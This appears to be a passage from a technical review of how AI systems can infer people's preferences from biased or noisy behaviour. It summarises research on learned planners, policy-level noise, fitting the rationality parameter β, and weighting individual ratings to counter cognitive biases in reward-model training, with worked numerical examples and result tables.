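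Chan and colleagues found that a roughly right model often suffices, but their finding gives only limited support for relying on one here. Their system could confuse steep discounting with a short planning horizon and still do well, but both biases lead people to give the future too little weight. The planning fallacy changes what the student expects her work to achieve, which is a different part of the Bellman update.

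Designers could include both biases and let the system infer which applies, as Evans and colleagues do with false beliefs and temptation. This helps if the record contains evidence that distinguishes them. For instance, if the student told a colleague on the first day that the paper would take two weeks, the planning fallacy becomes much more likely. Without such evidence, the answer depends on the prior. Evans and colleagues' model could represent her mistake as a false belief about the amount of work, but their uniform prior would make overestimates as likely as underestimates.

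Joint inference can at least keep both explanations open. An assistant that gives each a 50% probability has a reason to ask the student before it deletes anything. But the list of explanations has to include the true one, which may not be a bias at all. According to Chebolu and Dayan (2024), in *Optimal and sub-optimal temporal decisions can explain procrastination in a real-world task*, both sensible and poor decisions about timing can explain procrastination.

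### The price of a longer list

Every bias on the list makes the calculation larger. Suppose a grid has ten values for the utility of each of three kinds of restaurant, ten for one belief, ten for k and ten for β, and three types of person. The system then has to work out how each of 3 million possible people would behave throughout the town. Adding another bias with ten possible strengths raises that to 30 million.

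Memory is worse, because the system has to consider everything a person might think she has seen. For Zhu and colleagues' model, the cost of an exact answer grows as

(number of states)^t × t!

where t is the number of steps and t! is 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to t. With 10 states and 10 steps, this is about 3.6 × 10^16. Their approximation grows only in proportion to the number of guesses, states and steps. With 11 guesses about the rate of forgetting and 100 about the contents of memory for each, the figure is 110,000.

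Jacob and colleagues reduce the computation in another way, by using *anytime algorithms*, which can stop at any moment and give their best answer so far. A 20-step search passes through the answers that shorter searches would give, so one run provides the predictions for every limit up to 20 steps. This shortcut doesn't work for present bias, because a person who discounts steeply evaluates the same plans differently. Zhu and colleagues instead computed their user's behaviour in advance for 11 rates of forgetting, which is practical for one limitation but quickly becomes impractical for combinations of several.

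*What are biases anyway?* reports that there are many ways to build simple models of biased people and that none seems universal, because the word "bias" covers different kinds of mathematical object. Present bias changes a discount formula, forgetting changes a record of the past, and anchoring changes a judgement of price. A researcher therefore can't add them all by adjusting the same parameter, and faster computers would not help anyone write the list of biases to include.

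The researcher also has to decide what counts as a choice. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of a pilot who is attacked in the cockpit and hits back by reflex. The blow may reveal nothing about his values. A program that labels every movement in the video as an action would treat the blow as a choice, and the system inferring his values couldn't correct the error from the video, which doesn't show what went on in his mind.

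Most of these models also assume that a person's habits stay the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* criticizes both Evans and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues for this assumption. Someone who learns to avoid the doughnut shop after a month of giving in would look like Alice at first and Beth later, and a model with one fixed type would have to treat part of the record as noise.

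A partial list of biases can still be useful. Evans and colleagues keep β in their model, so a bias they left out can appear as noise, though the student's case shows that it can also appear as a preference. A single limitation can sometimes replace several biases on the list. For example, one rate of forgetting accounts for lingering, rechecking and guessing. Shah and colleagues agree that using known biases would be better if researchers knew all of them in advance. Since researchers don't, Shah and colleagues call for combining what psychologists already know with the flexibility of learning from data.

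## Learning the bias from data or adjusting the noise level

Shah and colleagues tested how well a system can learn a person's planner from her behaviour without being given a list of biases. A simpler approach is to keep noisy rationality and change only β, so that the system relies less on choices that are probably mistakes. Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function, so both approaches need outside information.

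### A planner learned from behaviour

The learned planner is a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. Shah and colleagues used a *value iteration network*, whose layers apply an approximate Bellman update ten times. The network learns its own transition probabilities, so it can learn to model someone who, for example, overestimates the risk of slipping.

The network is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in any of its numbers would change the predicted actions. If the rewards are known, training adjusts the network until it predicts what the person did. If the network is fixed, the same procedure adjusts the rewards instead.

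Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. They then need a second assumption to rule out a reversed planner, and they tried two:

- **Some rewards are known.** The first algorithm trains the network on tasks where the system knows what the person wants. It then fixes the network and infers the rewards in the other tasks.
- **People are close to optimal.** The second algorithm trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and uses it to make a first guess at the person's rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together until they fit her behaviour.

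The test used 12 simulated people on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic planner, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same planners with random noise added. Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first was also given the rewards for 7,000 of them. For comparison, the researchers also trained the network to imitate an optimal or a noisily rational person, then did not train it further.

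The score is the reward obtained by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. The middle columns average the paper's results for the six people in each group.

| Method | People without random slips | People with random slips | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
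| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions on average, but random slips affected these results more than biases did. Without noise, the network that assumed optimality scored 86.4% on the naive discounter and 87.3% on the optimal planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person who still reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a system that has inferred the location can go there and stay. When the optimal planner made random slips, the same network's score fell to 8.5%.

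The second algorithm seems to have learned more about how noisy people were than about how they were biased. Its lead over the noisy-rationality assumption comes almost entirely from the people without slips, for whom the assumption of optimality did about as well. For the noisy naive discounter, it scored 75.8% and the noisy-rationality assumption scored 77.3%, a difference within the margin of error. There is better evidence that the first algorithm learned a bias, since it scored 98.5% on the same person. But on the noisy overconfident person it scored 79.2%, compared with 84.1% for the noisy-rationality assumption.

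Without the near-optimal start, the inferred rewards were almost useless, but the network predicted behaviour better. On new maps with the same rewards, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal planner's actions, compared with 63.6% with the near-optimal start. It also scored the same 2.6% for all 12 people. The network had probably learned to reproduce their behaviour whatever the rewards were, like the indifferent planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

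#### The cost of an approximate planner

Shah and colleagues also replaced the network with a smoothed version of the exact Bellman calculation. For the optimal planner, this raised the score to 98.1%, from 86.9% with the first algorithm. The paper's text gives 86.2% for the second algorithm, but its full table of results gives 88.5% for adjusting the planner and the rewards together, and lists 86.2% under a variant that alternates between them. So the network loses about ten points through inaccurate planning alone. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning a bias.

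That conclusion applies to people who make no random slips. For the optimal planner with noise added, the exact calculation scored 8.7%, and across all 12 people it did worse than either learned planner. The results do not include an exact planner that assumed the right amount of noise, which would be a tougher comparison. The tests also used only simulated people and far more demonstrations than most users would provide. Shah and colleagues say it is a strong assumption that a person uses the same planner across tasks, because people may use different mental shortcuts for different kinds of task.

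### Errors that last

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, model lasting errors without first collecting thousands of demonstrations. Noisy rationality adds a new random error to every choice. Their model adds the error once, to the person's whole policy:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

A good policy is still more likely than a bad one, but someone with a bad policy keeps making the same mistakes. In the paper's example, a person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the system already knows the rewards, the policy model predicts route A on the fifth day, while noisy rationality still predicts route B because it treats each choice as independent of earlier ones.

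For example, suppose the motorway is worth 1 unit more to the commuter each morning and she has one of three habits. To simplify the arithmetic, we measure each habit's value per morning and set β = 2.

| Habit | Probability at the start | Probability after four mornings on the coast road |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway on 90% of mornings | 61% | 0.1% |
| Motorway on 50% of mornings | 27% | 17% |
| Motorway on 10% of mornings | 12% | 82% |

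At the start, the system expects her to take the coast road on 31% of mornings. After four mornings, it expects this on 83%.

Real tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a network that takes the current state and a string of random numbers, where each string produces a different policy. Training rewards the network for policies that are successful and varied. This training needs a simulator and the person's reward function, but no human data. A second network learns from thousands of simulated runs to predict a person's next action from everything the person has done so far. Laidlaw and Dragan also choose in advance how consistent to assume people are, and their setting favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

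The policy model was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model learned about each player only from a game lasting less than three minutes, but it did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players.

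The researchers also trained artificial partners and paired them with a simulated human that imitated recorded players. Partners trained with the policy model did better in all three kitchens than partners trained with noisy rationality. But partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that couldn't, so the benefit may have come mostly from training with a variety of plausible people rather than from adapting to the current one.

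#### What persistent errors do to reward inference

Laidlaw and Dragan knew the rewards in all these tests and left reward inference to future work. The commuter's three habits give some idea of what would change if the rewards were unknown. Suppose the system starts out thinking that the motorway and the coast road are equally likely to be the better road for her, and that the better one is ahead by 1 unit. She takes the coast road ten mornings in a row.

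Under noisy rationality with β = 2, each morning multiplies the odds in favour of the coast road by 7.4, so after ten trips they reach nearly 500 million to 1. If the noise applies to her habit instead, the odds reach only about 5 to 1, and further mornings hardly change them. The trips are good evidence of a coast-road habit, which is itself only limited evidence of what she values.

The system would still lean towards the coast road, so this model doesn't separate a bias from a preference, but it does prevent the false confidence that comes from counting one mistake ten times. With odds of 5 to 1, the system has reason to ask her or to look for other evidence, such as which road she would choose the evening before.

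### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase instead of leaving it at the usual value of 1. They give a person a reward function, such as points for reaching squares of certain colours, and ask her to treat it as her own goal while she demonstrates routes, compares routes or stops a robot. Since the reward function is known, the system can find the β that makes her responses most probable. It then uses this β to infer unknown goals.

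In simulations of noisily rational people, estimating β from five responses for each of four known reward functions worked almost as well as using the true β. Fitting β helped most when people made many mistakes, because the default value of 1 was then too high.

#### Why overestimating β costs more

Ghosal and colleagues explain why a β that is too high usually does more damage than one that is too low. If a person always chooses the best option, her true reward function is among those that fit best at any assumed β. If she makes a mistake, the probability of that mistake under her true reward function is at most

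exp(−assumed β × loss)

so a higher assumed β makes the truth look exponentially less plausible.

For example, suppose the commuter's real β is 0.5 and the motorway is 1 unit better than the coast road. She takes the motorway on only 62% of mornings, so she has a 28% chance of taking the coast road on most days of a five-day week. After a week with three coast trips and two motorway trips, the system compares the hypothesis that the motorway is better by 1 unit with the hypothesis that the coast road is better by 1 unit.

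| Assumed β | Odds in favour of the wrong road |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.5 (correct) | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 |

A system that assumed a value of 5 would be nearly certain after a slightly unlucky week. One that assumed 0.1 would still be uncertain and could correct itself later, but it would also learn slowly from good weeks.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low guess of β, which measures how reliably people choose, when no good estimate is available. A low guess can still lead a system that chooses its own questions to choose them poorly. In one simulation, people were very reliable when comparing two routes (β = 10) and very unreliable when demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A system that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how useful comparisons were, so it chose its questions poorly. Even when β was equally low for both, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations,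 because a noisy demonstrator can take many different routes that reveal nothing about her goals.

#### How much bias a fitted β can absorb

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were myopic, preferred extremes, or were too optimistic or pessimistic. These people were noisily rational about their distorted values, with β = 1. Fitting β reduced the loss for myopia and the preference for extremes, even though the default value of 1 already matched the randomness in the simulated people's behaviour. Fitting β did not help with optimism. In many cases, a system that knew the exact bias still did much better than one with a fitted β.

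Part of the reason is that the best-fitting β for a myopic person was similar whatever she wanted, so an estimate from one task carried over to the next. For an optimistic person, it varied more with her goals. But a stable estimate was not sufficient. In one case of extreme myopia, noisy rationality with a fitted β described the behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward function, so the system couldn't identify the true one.

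In the videos example, β = 0 fit best when the system was given the true values. If the system then used that β for similar choices with unknown values, it would ignore what the woman did and keep its prior. This is an improvement on becoming more confident in the wrong answer, but the system still wouldn't learn that the course is better.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. They fitted β on four and inferred the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which were difficult because the researchers made the controls slip. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit would be for others.

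### Giving each rating its own β

As the videos example showed, no single positive β can reverse a wrong ranking. Separate values of β can, under certain conditions. Training a reward model minimises the sum over all ratings of

−ln [1 / (1 + exp(−β × (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)))]

If two answers start with equal scores, each rating pushes up the chosen answer's score in proportion to its β. The worse answer therefore ends up with the lower score only if

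(ratings for the worse answer) × (their β) < (ratings for the better answer) × (their β)

If β is the same for both groups of ratings, it cancels out and the majority's answer wins. In the business-plan example, 62% of ratings favour the flattering answer and 38% favour the accurate one, so the accurate answer wins if its ratings have a β more than 62/38 ≈ 1.6 times as high.

Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge to set these values. For each rating, the judge estimates the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the answer the rater chose. The system then computes

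β = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (threshold − estimated probability of bias)))

so β is close to 1 for a rating that looks sound and close to 0 for one that looks biased. For their larger dataset, Horter and colleagues set the steepness to 30 and the threshold to 0.4. A probability of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.05. When three out of four simulated raters chose the biased answer, a fixed β of 1 put that answer 1.1 units ahead. With these two values, the correct answer ends up about 2.6 units ahead instead.

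#### When separate weights work

The weights must depend on which answer the rater chose. When Horter and colleagues made β depend only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, they got 9.4% correct answers on their smaller dataset, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When β depended only on the chosen answer, they got 54.6%. Giving each question a random β did not help either.

Weights that don't depend on which answer was chosen can still reverse a ranking if the same feature appears in ratings of different quality. Suppose praise wins 75 of 100 hurried comparisons but only 40 of 100 unhurried ones. It wins 115 of 200 overall, so a reward model with one β scores praise too highly. If the hurried ratings have a β of 0.2 and the others a β of 1, the hurried ones favour praise by 0.2 × (75 − 25) = 10 and the unhurried ones count against it by 60 − 40 = 20, so praise gets the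 lower score. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a similar change for sequences of actions, in which β depends on the state. This could represent the driver who is careful at one junction and careless at another.

Every version works only if some raters choose correctly. If all raters prefer the flattering answer, no set of positive weights can rank the accurate one higher.

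#### Results with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues trained reward models on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, then used those reward models to train a language model, Mistral 7B. The table shows how often the trained model chose the correct answer on 2,900 test questions. Before this training, the model chose correctly 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β of 1 | Separate β for each rating |
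|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, the model trained with the fixed β performed close to chance. When most labels were biased, it nearly always gave the biased answer, and other fixed values of β between 0.1 and 0.9 did no better. The separate weights also improved a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Training with them did not significantly change Mistral's accuracy on a general test of truthfulness.

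The correction depends mostly on how well the judge identifies the more biased answer. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias where the judge did this over 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds where it did little better than chance. The judge also made consistent errors on some biases, which Horter and colleagues corrected by checking 20 labelled examples of each kind and reversing its verdicts on those biases.

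Under this scheme, β no longer measures how reliably people choose. In the three-to-one example, the final scores imply that a rater has a 92% chance of picking the correct answer and a 47% chance of picking the biased one. These add up to more than 100%, so the formula no longer describes a rater's choice. It still works as a way to weight evidence, but that depends on the judge knowing which choices are mistakes.

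That is reasonable for questions with correct answers, such as the Linda puzzle. But a judge has no agreed answer to apply to the woman's choice between videos and the course. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and defend the method for biases that psychologists have long studied. Their experiments can't test the risk because they used simulated raters and questions with known answers.

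#### A separate β for each feature

A person can also judge one aspect of an option well and overlook another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider someone teaching a robot to carry coffee who carefully keeps it away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. An ordinary system would infer that she doesn't mind the robot coming close to people.

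Their robot discards what the demonstrations implied about the neglected feature and asks her to compare two movements that differ in it. It can also tell her which feature to consider. It then interprets her answer with a separate β for each feature. β is zero for the features she was told to ignore, so her answer doesn't change the robot's beliefs about them.

In simulation, discarding the misleading evidence improved the reward from the robot's choices by an average of 13.0% over a standard method after five questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding this evidence and telling people what to consider each significantly improved the inferred rewards, and doing both worked better than doing either alone. But the robot already knew which features the earlier teaching had neglected, and participants received a list of the goals they were supposed to pursue.

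Asking about one feature at a time can also hide trade-offs. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot improved over the first few directed questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant also wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not tested this.

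### People who are still learning

All these methods assume that the way a person chooses doesn't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead analyses people whose choices improve over time, starting with anyone whose average loss per choice shrinks towards zero.

A system can find her favourite by assuming that whatever she chose last time is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the system loses at most 1 unit more than she does in total. So if she loses 10 units over a year while finding the best route to work, a system that repeats her previous day's choice loses no more than 11. However, the system is only imitating her a day late. The guarantee means little for someone with a persistent bias, because her own losses keep growing.

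No rule is guaranteed to recover the strength of a person's preferences from her behaviour. The proof uses the example of someone who always picks the first of several options. She makes no mistakes whether that option is worth 1 and the others nothing, or all of them are equally good. Because her behaviour is the same in both cases, any estimate must be wrong in at least one of them, however long the system observes her.

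The system can learn more if she is noisily rational about her current estimates of each option and those estimates approach the true values. It can then pool all her choices and solve the usual formula for the gap in value between the options. Suppose the motorway is better by 1 unit and β = 1, but for her first 20 mornings in town she believes the coast road is better by 1 unit.

| Mornings observed | Expected share on the motorway | Inferred advantage of the motorway |
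|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27% | −1.00 |
| 100 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 72% | 0.95 |

The person's early mistakes stay in the record, but her later choices outnumber them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that the average error shrinks with more observation, at a rate that depends on how quickly she learns. The guarantee is weaker for options she rarely chooses, because when an option makes up a tiny share of her choices, a small error in that share produces a large error in the option's inferred value.

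The system also has to know β, and the person's estimates have to approach the truth. The woman with present bias doesn't meet the second condition if experience doesn't change how she weighs tonight against tomorrow. The paper gives mathematical proofs but no experiments, and it leaves open whether a system can efficiently match the improving person's choice probabilities.

### What each method has to know in advance

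| Method | Information needed in advance | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|
| Planner learned from known rewards | The person's rewards in many similar tasks | None |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | That people are close to optimal; many demonstrations | None |
| Noise over whole policies | The rewards, a simulator and how consistent people are | Predictions of recorded games |
| One fitted β | Responses to a few known reward functions | 7 people |
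| Separate β for each rating | A judge of which choices are biased, with some labelled examples | None |
| Separate β for each feature | Which features the earlier teaching neglected | 12 people |
| Pooling the choices of a learner | β, and that her estimates approach the truth | None |

Known rewards may be the easiest of these to obtain, since researchers can assign a goal and pay people for reaching it. But an assigned goal may not provoke the bias that matters. If the woman earned points in a game and received the money a week later, the game would offer nothing as immediately pleasurable as a video. She might play almost perfectly, and the system would infer a high β. It would then treat her evenings of videos as stronger evidence that she prefers them, which is the more harmful direction of error. Ghosal and colleagues warn against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational, even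 with a carefully fitted β, particularly where a wrong inference could endanger someone.
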